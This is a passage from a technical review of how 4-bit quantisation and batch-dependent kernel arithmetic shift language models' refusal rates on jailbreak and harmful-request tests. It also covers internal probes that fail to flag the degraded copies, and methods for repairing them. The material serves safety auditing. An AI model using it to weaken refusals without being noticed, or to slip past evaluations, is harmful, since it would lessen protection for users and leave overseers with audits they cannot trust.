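Two 4-bit copies of a model can use the same amount of memory and still refuse at different rates. In Kaya's jailbreak test, a round-to-nearest copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often than the original. An AWQ copy, also at 4.50 bits per weight, complied 1.0 point more often, which is within sampling error.

Such shifts may occur because any disturbance of this size pushes a given model in the same direction. Some models would then always refuse less after rounding and others would always refuse more, so audit results would differ because the audits tested different models. Alternatively, the direction could depend on which weights rounding raises, which it lowers and by how much. Each quantisation method changes the weights differently, so audit results could then differ even for the same model.

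Researchers can separate these explanations by disturbing the weights as much as rounding does, but in a different pattern. Gong and colleagues tried this on general tasks in 2024 and, according to Kaya, found that artificial disturbances matched quantisation in some model families but not in others. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found similarly mixed results on multiple-choice questions. A 1.7-billion-weight model scored 61.8% after rounding and 50.0% after random noise of the same power, while a 0.6-billion-weight model did slightly worse after rounding than after the first draw of noise. Kaya's November 2026 study made the comparison for refusal.

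### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya gave the originals and copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B the same prompts from the two tests described earlier. One test has 562 harmful requests with prefilled replies, and the other has 400 jailbreak prompts without prefill. The 8-bit copies, whose overall rates had barely changed, served as a comparison.

In the prefilled test, the judge labelled only the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B harmful on 68 prompts and only the original harmful on 33:

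(68 − 33) / 562 = +6.2 percentage points

In the jailbreak test, only the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied on 13 prompts, and only the original complied on 54:

(13 − 54) / 400 = −10.3 percentage points

Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 68 to 33 less than once in a thousand tries, and one at least as uneven as 54 to 13 less than once in a million. No other combination of model and test showed a significant shift after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

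General damage to the models doesn't explain the shifts. Kaya measured how much probability each copy assigned to the original's replies to 200 harmless prompts. Of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B lost the least probability at 4 bits, about 4% per token, yet had the largest shift. The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which had not shifted, lost more probability than copies of that model in any other format.

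The size of the Qwen2.5-3B shift is uncertain because the judge's labels did not always match those made by hand. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand, in random order and without seeing which build had written them. These labels matched the judge's on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model, and for two of the three models the agreement fell below the standard Kaya had set in advance. The hand labels do confirm the direction of the shift. Among the prompts where the judge had labelled only one of the two replies harmful, Kaya found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 cases and only the original's reply harmful in 9.

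Kaya's estimate of 19.4 points for the whole set is much less certain than that count, because it uses 25 labelled pairs to represent the 393 prompts for which the judge found neither reply harmful. Each pair stands for about 16 prompts, so changing one label could move the estimate by 2.8 points.

Kaya was also the only annotator and saw both replies to a prompt side by side. Most replies hit the 128-token limit, but the shifts did not shrink when Kaya tripled it on 150 prompts. Kaya preregistered the main tests, writing them down before collecting the data, but did so in a private code repository instead of a public registry, so outsiders have to ask for the history to check the dates.

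### Errors of the same size in different patterns

Kaya then built altered 16-bit models from the two originals whose copies had shifted. Let *W* be a weight matrix and *E* its 4-bit rounding error. Every altered model uses *W* plus either some version of *E* or random noise of the same size.

The table gives the errors each control would add to the four weights from the earlier example (−0.30, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.45), followed by the shifts in Kaya's two tests. Ordinary rounding changes only the third weight, from 0.12 to 0.10. A positive shift means more harmful or compliant replies than the original model gave.

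| Build | Errors on the four weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | 0, 0, −0.02, 0 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, stored in 16 bits | 0, 0, −0.02, 0 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed | 0, 0, +0.02, 0 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three versions | for example −0.02, 0, 0, 0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three versions | for example 0.01, −0.01, −0.01, 0.01 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
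| Half size | 0, 0, −0.01, 0 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | 0, 0, −0.04, 0 | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Storing the real error in a 16-bit model reproduced both shifts, so they came from the changed weights rather than from the 4-bit format or the kernels that read it.

The reversed build changes the same weights by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Both estimates changed sign, whereas reversing the error would make no difference if only its size mattered. Neither reversed result is statistically significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the result for the real copy.

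Shuffling moves the errors to different weights within each group of 64 without changing their values. The Gaussian builds replace the errors with random numbers drawn from a bell curve and match only the total size of the error in each row of the matrix. The six random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differs significantly from zero.

The half-size and double-size builds showed that the effect scales with the error. From the reversed build to the double-size one, the shift changed almost linearly, rising by about 4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5-3B and falling by about 7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B.

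A first-order approximation predicts most of these results. Let *m* be the gap between the scores of a refusing and a complying first token, and let *gᵢ* be the rate at which *m* changes with weight *i*. If the error is small, multiplying it by *a* changes the gap by about

Δm ≈ a × (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + …)

Suppose the gap *m* rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and falls by 2 per unit of the second, and the errors in those weights are −0.02 and 0.01. The gap then changes by 3 × (−0.02) − 2 × 0.01 = −0.08. Reversing the signs of both errors gives +0.08, and halving the errors gives −0.04. Swapping the errors between the two weights gives 3 × 0.01 − 2 × (−0.02) = +0.07, so the same two errors can raise or lower *m* depending on which weight each one affects. Over many random error patterns, such changes tend to cancel out.

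The approximation is not exact, and part of Llama-3.2-3B's shift did not reverse when the error was reversed. Averaging the real and reversed results puts that part at (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 points, about a third of the full shift. The model may generally comply less when its weights are disturbed, though the confidence interval for this part of the shift reaches zero.

The Llama-3.2-3B build with half-size error is the most worrying for anyone who judges copies by general quality. It complied 5.8 points less often than the original, but gave the original's harmless replies only about 0.5% less probability per token. Doubling the error to full size nearly doubled the change in compliance, while the loss in log-probability grew more than sevenfold, from 0.005 to 0.038. A quantity near its minimum typically changes with the square of a small disturbance, or faster, so a likelihood check is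 least sensitive when the disturbance is small.

### What the controls leave open

Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error. The controls support this, but they don't show that rounding errors are unusual compared with other errors of the same size. One shuffled build of Llama-3.2-3B complied 7.3 points less often than the original, and one Gaussian build complied 6.5 points more often; both changes are individually significant. The six random results for that model have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real quantized copy is less than two standard deviations from their average.

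Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the real copy had already shifted, which makes it less surprising that the real copy shifted further than any of the six random builds. The confidence intervals for the random average account for variation in the choice of prompts but not in the random draws. The results would look much the same if rounding were an arbitrary disturbance with an unpredictable direction.

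The shuffled Llama-3.2-3B builds averaged −4.8 points, almost half of the real shift, while the Gaussian ones averaged +2.5. Shuffling within a group preserves the group's average error, so these builds keep a little of the real error pattern. With three builds of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance.

How strongly a model reacts seems to depend partly on the model. In the prefilled test, Kaya also ran four controls on Qwen3-4B, whose 4-bit copy had not shifted. All four stayed within 1.1 points of the original.

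Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, provide some evidence from a larger model, Llama-3-8B. They measured perplexity, a model's average uncertainty when predicting text, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.0 and the success rate from 10.7% to 21.0%. Adding random noise to the weights raised perplexity more, to 10.4, but raised the success rate only to 14.7%. Two other judges gave the same ordering. The rounding and noise errors were not equal in size, so this comparison is less controlled than Kaya's, but it too suggests that general damage is a poor predictor of lost refusals.

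Enough noise can be harmful. The success rate kept rising as Liu and colleagues increased the noise. Kaya reports that Peng and colleagues found in 2024 that random weight changes leave a model's average safety intact if the weights stay within a certain distance of the original. So an average effect near zero for random errors the size of 4-bit rounding is little evidence about the effect of larger errors.

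Kaya compared real quantisation methods by calculating, for each matrix, the cosine between each method's error and the round-to-nearest error, where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 an unrelated one. GPTQ had a median cosine of about 0.3, and it moved Llama-3.2-3B in the same direction as round-to-nearest, by −5.2 points. MXFP4 had a cosine of only 0.07, yet it moved the model further in that direction, by −16.0 points. Unrelated errors can move a model in the same direction by chance, so the overall similarity between errors doesn't predict which copies will behave alike.

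### Decision margins

The simplest account of why narrow decision margins flip treats rounding as random noise added to the margin:

m′ = m + ε

Here *m* is the original margin, *m′* the margin in the quantised copy and *ε* a random number that averages zero. If *ε* follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the probability that the decision flips is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With *σ* = 0.4, a margin of 0.2 is half a standard deviation from zero and flips 31% of the time. A margin of 0.8 flips 2.3% of the time, and one of 3.0 practically never.

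*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score replies so that training can favour the better ones. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, 88.9% to 100% of the flipped comparisons had original margins smaller than 2*σ*. The formula worked less well when ordinary chat models acted as judges. For Qwen2.5-3B with 4-bit round-to-nearest weights, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

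Random noise explains why individual prompts switch between refusal and compliance more easily than it explains a change in the overall refusal rate. Suppose a prompt's margin is the score for refusing minus the score for complying, and equal numbers of prompts have margins of +0.2 and −0.2. Gaussian noise with *σ* = 0.4 flips about 31% of each set, so many prompts switch but the refusal rate stays the same. The rate changes if more prompts lie close to zero on one side than on the other, or if quantisation pushes the margins in a common direction.

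A slightly richer formula can describe both kinds of change:

m′ = c × m + b + ε

If *b* is −0.3, a margin of +0.2 becomes −0.1 before any noise, so the copy complies with a request that the original refused. A margin of −0.2 becomes −0.5, and the copy still complies, so the net shift is towards compliance. If *b* is zero and the factor *c* is 0.5, no margin changes sign, but every margin is halved and so is easier for noise to reverse. A margin of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4, and its chance of flipping rises from 2.3% to 16%.

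The factor *c* stands for the shrinkage that Wu and colleagues reported in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026). *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes this shrinkage as roughly linear.

Razan and Shivam (2026) studied refusal directly in *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*. As Kaya describes the study, they compared how random weight noise and real 4-bit errors affected the margin at the first token. The refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins, as the account predicts. But the noise model predicted too few flips, so real rounding had some effect that this kind of random noise did not capture.

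*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents, which are models that call software tools. If a model occasionally makes a certain mistake before quantisation, it probably has narrow margins in those cases, so quantisation should make the mistake more common. Gemma-4 sometimes invented tools that didn't exist, and did so more often after quantisation. Qwen-3.6 rarely made this mistake, and its rate barely changed.

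However, a high failure rate in the original model is not enough to predict a shift in refusal. On the 200 jailbreak prompts that Kaya used for development, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 48.5% and Llama-3.2-3B with 45.0%. Both should therefore have had many prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying, yet only Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate shifted significantly on the 400 test prompts.

Kaya's tests with sampling show how much a label can vary without any rounding. Two sampled runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B gave different labels on 18.9% of the prefilled prompts, and a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy gave different labels on 19.4%. On the prefilled prompts, the copy therefore behaved like another sample from the original. For Qwen2.5-3B, rounding changed the rate and made labels for individual prompts vary more from run to run.

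### Large activations

A rounding error in a weight does more damage when the weight multiplies a large input, as AWQ's design assumes. Models often have a few activations far larger than the rest, called outliers. AWQ's sample text may not produce the same outliers as a harmful request or a jailbreak.

Normalisation makes the effect of large values harder to predict. An entry that is large compared with the rest of its vector stays relatively large after normalisation, and it magnifies errors in the weights it is multiplied by. But when the whole vector is long, normalisation divides it by a large number, which also shrinks any error already in the vector. A large residual stream can therefore increase some errors and reduce others.

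Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, studied several 3-bit and 4-bit quantisation methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They found that the magnitude of the original model's residual stream helps predict which texts a quantised copy will handle badly. Different methods also tended to fail on the same texts, with the correlation between their errors on web text averaging 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods.

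This is compatible with Kaya's finding that the choice of method matters, because the two studies measured different things. Chang and colleagues measured how badly quantization affected the model on each text, while Kaya measured whether refusals became more or less common. Two methods can affect the same prompts, with one making refusals more common and the other making them less common.

### Why internal probes miss the shifts

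Quantisation barely changes the refusal direction, even in copies that have mostly stopped refusing. Kadadekar compared the direction in AWQ and GPTQ copies with the direction in the 16-bit models and found a cosine above 0.97 (an angle of at most 14 degrees) in every case, including copies whose refusal rates had fallen by more than 50 points. According to Kaya, Chhabra and Khalili had reported in 2025 that the cosines were above 0.99 for 8-bit and AWQ copies.

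Quantisation can change whether a model refuses without changing its refusal direction, partly because that direction is the difference between two averages, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. Suppose harmful prompts have an average position of 3 along the direction, harmless prompts average 1, and the model refuses when the position exceeds 2.5. If quantisation lowers every position by 1, the averages become 2 and 0. The difference is still 2 and points the same way, so the cosine similarity between the original and quantised directions is exactly 1, but the typical harmful prompt no longer triggers a refusal. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would not detect a weaker refusal signal. Later layers may respond differently even to an unchanged signal, because quantisation has changed their weights too.

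Measuring each prompt's position along the direction should avoid the first two problems. Kaya did this for 15 builds of Qwen2.5-3B, including the controls. In the prefilled test, the real 4-bit copy, which had become more harmful, moved away from refusal by 0.80, as expected. But the MXFP4 copy moved by 0.61 and one Gaussian build by 0.66, and neither gave significantly more harmful replies. Across all 15 builds, the link between position and behaviour was not statistically significant. In Llama-3.2-3B the link was barely significant, and the double-size build refused far more often even though it moved away from refusal internally.

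Kadadekar tried three other internal measures on the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ models. Neither the model's uncertainty about its first token nor the reliability of its confidence distinguished the dangerous copies, which had lost their refusals without becoming visibly worse in general. The third measure covered the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These took on 1.39 times as much quantisation error as other neurons, which could plausibly weaken safety training. But the excess also appeared in other copies, so it cannot identify the dangerous ones.

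Prosvirnin and colleagues used a more elaborate probe, which reads a model's internal state just before it starts to reply. For each layer, the probe lists the 100 vocabulary tokens the model is most prepared to use later and counts how many relate to danger or refusal. The SafetyAUC score is the probability that a random dangerous prompt produces a higher count than a random harmless one that sounds dangerous. A score of 1 means the counts separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

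Converting a model to 8 bits changed the score by at most 0.011. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B had the largest drop among the six models, from 0.895 to about 0.854, but its replies became slightly less harmful and it refused slightly more often. The probe also detected more words associated with compliance on dangerous prompts in the 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, but the share of harmful replies stayed at 4.8% in one and fell from 6.7% to 5.4% in the other.

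Prosvirnin's team interpret such changes as a loss of safety margin that ordinary tests may not reveal. They could be right if other attacks succeeded more often on the same copies, but they tested only one set of direct requests, so their results can't show this. So far, no internal measure has reliably predicted which quantised copies will change their refusal rate.

### Repairing a quantised copy

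Chen and colleagues designed the Q-resafe patch to restore refusals after quantisation. They give each prompt to the original model and the quantised copy, and label the original's reply as the better one. They train the copy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. No human has to label the replies, but making the patch requires the original or another well-trained model.

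To limit side effects, the patch changes only the weights that seem most important for safety. Its score for each weight *w* is

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

where *L* measures how improbable the model finds a given reply. The product estimates how much *L* would change if the weight became zero. By default, the method updates the top 60% of weights, recalculates the ranking from time to time, and stores the changes in the same low-precision format as the rest of the copy.

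In one test on 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the patch lowered the success rate of harmful instructions from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 GPU-hours. Updating every weight lowered the rate to 1.6% but took 2.1 GPU-hours, while updating only 20% of the weights lowered it to 13.9% in half a GPU-hour. The patched models also scored higher than the unpatched one on a general conversation benchmark.

Preference training seems to account for most of the safety improvement. Applied to a 4-bit copy without selecting weights, it reached the same 2.4% success rate as Q-resafe but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2, so selecting weights mainly saves time.

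Fine-tuning probably caused most of the damage that the patch repaired, because the unpatched rate of 42.2% almost exactly matches the QLoRA copy's rate, and that copy was nearly as harmful at 8 bits. These results therefore don't show how well the patch repairs damage from rounding alone.

A second version of Q-resafe requires no training and keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits while rounding the rest to 4. At a sampling temperature of 0.95, harmful instructions succeeded on Llama-2 29.8% of the time before quantisation, 37.1% with AWQ and 30.6% with this version of Q-resafe. By these figures, AWQ added 7.3 percentage points, but the paper's text reports 12.6 for the same temperature. An increase of 12.6 points would put the AWQ copy at 42.4%, a rate the detailed results list under a different sampling setting.

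This version could use a lot of memory. If it also protected the default 60% of weights, the average would be 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. An ordinary 8-bit copy would be smaller, and 8-bit copies rarely change in behaviour.

Xia and Pang (2026), in *SandwichQuant*, change far fewer numbers by training only the scales in the normalisation layers and leaving the quantised weights fixed. Each scale affects one entry of the vector at every position. In a heavily quantised Qwen3-8B, this recovered more of the lost performance than training the same number of ordinary weights. Each stage of training takes 200 steps, and the method adds no computation when the model runs. Their language-model tests measure perplexity and accuracy but not refusal.

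Another option is to protect safety while choosing the rounded values. Wee and colleagues proposed a method for this, alignment-aware quantisation, in 2025. It addresses an omission in GPTQ and AWQ, which don't take refusals into account. Chen and colleagues also describe building safety into quantisation as a promising alternative to repairing a copy afterwards.

Liu and colleagues instead prepare the original model before anyone quantises it. They begin with 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short refinement that rewards the model for staying safe when its weights change. At each refinement step, they add a random disturbance *v* to the weights θ, then subtract it, and compare the training loss *f* in the two cases:

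g = v × (f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)) / (2β)

The small number β sets the size of the disturbance. Moving the weights against *g* takes them towards whichever disturbed version had the lower loss. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss in a neighbourhood around the weights, not only at their exact values. The team also quantised and disturbed one layer at a time to find the layers where this harmed safety most, and refined only those.

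The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama-3-8B, according to the main judge.

| | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| After ordinary safety training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| After refinement as well | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. With 4-bit weights, the refinement made no difference to this measure, although two other judges recorded slightly lower rates. It helped most clearly when the activations also had 4 bits, where the rate fell from 25.0% to 17.7% according to one of those judges. The rates are multiples of 1/300, which suggests that the test used about 300 requests, so differences of two or three points are within sampling error.

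The refinement adds little training time. It took 152 seconds after 1,147 seconds of ordinary safety training, an increase of 13%, and needed about a third of the peak memory. It is also done only once, before release, whereas a patch such as Q-resafe has to be fitted to each copy. But random disturbances can prepare a model only for errors that resemble them on average, and the copies in Kaya's study shifted because of their particular errors.

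## Batch size, kernels and hardware: identical weights, different answers

Quantisation changes a model's weights, but a model can also give different answers when its weights stay the same. The same prompt sent twice to the same server may get two different replies, even with greedy decoding, because rounding can differ between runs. Any fast 16-bit computation involves some rounding of this kind. Running copies of a model can also differ because of mistakes or settings, such as a mismatched chat template, and these can have much larger effects.

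### Why the order of additions matters

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). In floating-point arithmetic the two can differ, because the chip rounds after each addition. Between 256 and 512, neighbouring BF16 values are 2 apart, so BF16 cannot store 257. That number lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the value whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256. Therefore

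(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

In the first line, each 1 is too small to change the total, but in the second, the two 1s first add up to 2, which is large enough to change it.

Real kernels often avoid this error by multiplying 16-bit numbers but keeping the running total in FP32, and rounding to BF16 only at the end. The example above then gives 258 in either order. But long FP32 sums still depend slightly on the order. If one order gives 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the totals fall on opposite sides of 257, the halfway point between 256 and 258, so the kernel stores 256 in one case and 258 in the other. Any single sum rarely lands so close to a boundary, but a model computes a huge number of sums for every token.

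Yuan and colleagues give two examples of how the order of addition can affect a total. In BF16, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 gives about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise, while FP32 gives the same total either way. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last digit of the total even in FP32.

### From server traffic to a different reply

The kernels that generate text produce exactly the same output when given exactly the same batch of requests. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that replies mostly don't vary for the reason commonly given, which is that a graphics chip adds up results from its many parallel cores in whatever order they finish. The kernels hardly ever add numbers that way. The company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one chip and got the same result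 every time, down to the last bit.

Batch size varies with traffic. When traffic is heavy, the server processes many requests together, and each core can compute whole sums alone. When traffic is light, this would leave most cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial totals. In the BF16 example, a single core that adds 256, 1 and 1 in turn gets 256. If one core holds the 256 while another adds the two 1s, the combined total is 258. For small batches, the software may also use a different chip instruction that adds numbers in a different order.

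The resulting differences pass through the remaining layers and slightly change the scores of the possible next tokens. When the top scores are close, this can change which token is chosen and so alter the rest of the reply. Other users' requests affect the reply only by changing how the chip divides up the work, and none of their content leaks into it.

RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention all contain sums that the software can split in this way. In attention, the grouping can also depend on how much of the conversation the server has already processed. Suppose a kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32. If it handles 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks. If 80 of them are already in memory and the kernel handles the 48 new ones separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. With five blocks instead of four, the kernel adds the numbers in a different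 order.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so this first divergence was harmless.

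### Effects on accuracy and reply length

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect test results. For each model and number format, they calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, using greedy decoding throughout. They also calculated the standard deviation of reply length for each question and averaged these across questions. The table shows the results for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Of the four models, only the two DeepSeek ones write out long chains of thought.

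| Model | Accuracy, in points: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Length, in tokens: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The largest accuracy figure, 9.15 points, equals a little under three problems, because the test has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points in BF16, 1.12 in FP16 and 0.12 in FP32. More than 90% of its MATH500 replies in BF16 diverged at some point, but most of those changes evidently didn't affect whether the final answer was right.

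Long replies give a model more chances to reach a near-tie, which helps explain why the reasoning models varied most. Their replies could also run to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other models, so reply length could vary far more.

FP32 reduced the share of diverging MATH500 replies to 2.2%, but it takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan's team therefore developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Higher precision shrinks the rounding errors and so makes reversals rarer, but it doesn't keep the order of addition constant, so a few replies still change.

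Diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right, can also give different answers while their overall accuracy stays nearly the same. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested these models on two common-sense benchmarks in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*. Switching the number format or the graphics hardware changed between 0.5% and 1% of the answers, while overall accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.14 points.

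### Which tokens are most sensitive

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at token probabilities instead of finished text. They tested four models with 8 to 12 billion weights on three Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend 910. They ran each test prompt 50 times in BF16, in batches with other questions, and compared the probabilities up to the first token where the replies diverged.

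Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 percentage points. The large changes occurred at tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The softmax function explains this pattern. If only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by *m*, the probability of the first is

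p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A small change δ in the gap then changes the probability by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) × δ

With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.1 percentage points. Fu and colleagues found that the scores varied by similar amounts regardless of the probability, as they should if this account is correct.

The amount of variation was similar across all four chips, and across four versions of Google's Gemma 3 with between 270 million and 12 billion weights. The team measured how much results varied on each chip, not how far they differed between chips, so two types of chip could still give different answers.

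The study also found more variation with larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones. These results may not conflict, because the two teams measured different things. Yuan's team fixed the batch size and compared runs on two chips with runs on four, while Fu's team repeated the test on a single chip with other questions in the batch.

### Batch-invariant kernels

The direct remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab did this by using a single kernel configuration for every batch, even where another would be faster. For attention, an ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens among four cores, with 250 each, but use a different number of cores at another batch size. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one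 of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. On one chip, Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds, about 60% longer than with the standard version, after the team improved the attention kernel. Developers of SGLang, another serving program, have since adopted the approach, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

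The same kernels can help during training. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's replies and another updates its weights. Small numerical differences between the two programs mean that the model learns from replies slightly different from those it would have given. In a Thinking Machines Lab test on mathematics problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when the team ignored this mismatch. Training ran smoothly when both programs computed exactly the same numbers, or when the team applied a statistical correction.

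Batch-invariant kernels may still add numbers in a different order on another type of chip or a new software version, which can change the answer. They also don't improve the replies they make repeatable, so a model that wrongly complies with a request will do so every time.

### Does batching change refusals?

The studies discussed so far show that batching can change a model's words, but none of them tests refusal. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) brings together four studies that do. Using greedy decoding, they compare a model's reply to a prompt sent alone with its reply to the same prompt in a batch. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning are the control, since batching might disturb all answers equally.

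In the first study, on three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, batching changed the result in about 0.16% of safety comparisons, or one in 600, after correction for scoring errors. The uncorrected rate was 0.51%, against 0.14% for capability comparisons, which made batching seem to affect safety nearly four times as much as capability. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were genuine. In most of the others, the model had behaved the same way both times and the scoring program had misread a change of wording.

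That is close to the uncorrected rate for capability, so scoring errors could explain most of the original gap. A program can easily check whether a model chose answer B, but it has to detect a refusal from its phrasing, which batching often changes. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026) describes one such error in an earlier list of 49 changes from the same study. The scoring program detected refusals written with a straight apostrophe but missed those with a curly one. Correcting this removed five changes from the list.

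Of the 44 that remained, 26 were towards less safe behaviour and 18 towards safer behaviour. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

Banterhearts also repeated the test on 187 prompts per model and again found more changes in safety labels (1.68%) than in capability labels (0.42%). The repeat is weaker support than it seems because the researchers deliberately included prompts whose labels had changed, or come close to changing, in the first test. Since the kernels are deterministic, rerunning those prompts on the same kind of chip should reproduce many of the same changes. Between 7% and 11% of replies differed from the unbatched version in at least one character, but few of these differences changed a label.

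The second study extended the comparison from three small models to 15 models, and the apparent bias against safety disappeared. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives the combined rates as 0.75% for safety labels and 0.80% for capability labels. The safety rate ranged from zero in TinyLlama to 2.39% in Phi-2. Among the changes with a clear direction, 159 were from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance, so batching made these models refuse slightly more often overall.

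These rates probably also overstate the real effect, because the second study relied entirely on automatic phrase matching. If only 17 in 63 changes were genuine, as in the first study, the true rate of change on safety prompts would be about 0.2%. In addition, more than half of the "safety" prompts tested social bias or truthfulness, not refusal.

The share of a model's replies whose text changed at all was a good predictor of how much the model was affected (correlation 0.91), while the type of safety training was not. Some of that correlation is automatic, since a label can change only if the text does. The share is still useful in practice, because comparing two texts requires no judge.

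In the third study, Kadadekar tested whether a model's response depends on which other requests share its batch, for example whether harmful requests make the model more compliant with others. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the study could only have detected a change of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate in the first study. Kadadekar could also confirm that the requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases.

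Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards less safe behaviour. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 143* withdrew its first version for calling the result a "clean null" without mentioning this imbalance. An average near zero can hide a consistent direction among rare changes, so the imbalance deserves a follow-up. But so few changes can also suggest a direction that isn't there, and some of the 31 may be repeats of one another because the same prompts ran with several sets of neighbours.

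In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by taking 55 cases in which a label had changed in the first study and rerunning them on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. With standard kernels, the label changed between the single and batched runs in 22 cases and the text of the reply changed in 25. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or replies changed. Because the text followed the same pattern as the labels, the result doesn't depend on the scoring program.

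This is strong evidence that the order of addition caused the changes on that system. It doesn't show how common they are, because Kadadekar chose cases that had changed before. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) also shows that only 4 of the 22 involved jailbreak prompts, while 10 came from a test of social bias and 8 from a test of truthfulness. The first study used a laptop graphics chip, and 33 of its 55 changes didn't recur on the H100, which suggests that the affected prompts differ from chip to chip.

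Some stable answers were unsafe. With batch-invariant kernels, 19 of the 55 cases got the lowest possible score both alone and in a batch. Only 11 of the 55 were capability questions, so at least eight of the 19 were safety prompts.

Banterhearts concludes that the effect of batching is too small to justify deterministic kernels for most uses, as it estimates they would cut throughput by about 34%. All the models had fewer than 15 billion weights, and none of the four studies used sampling. Kadadekar recommends first checking the effect of quantisation, which is usually much larger, and then testing refusals with the batch size and kernels that users will get.

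### Faults in a deployed service

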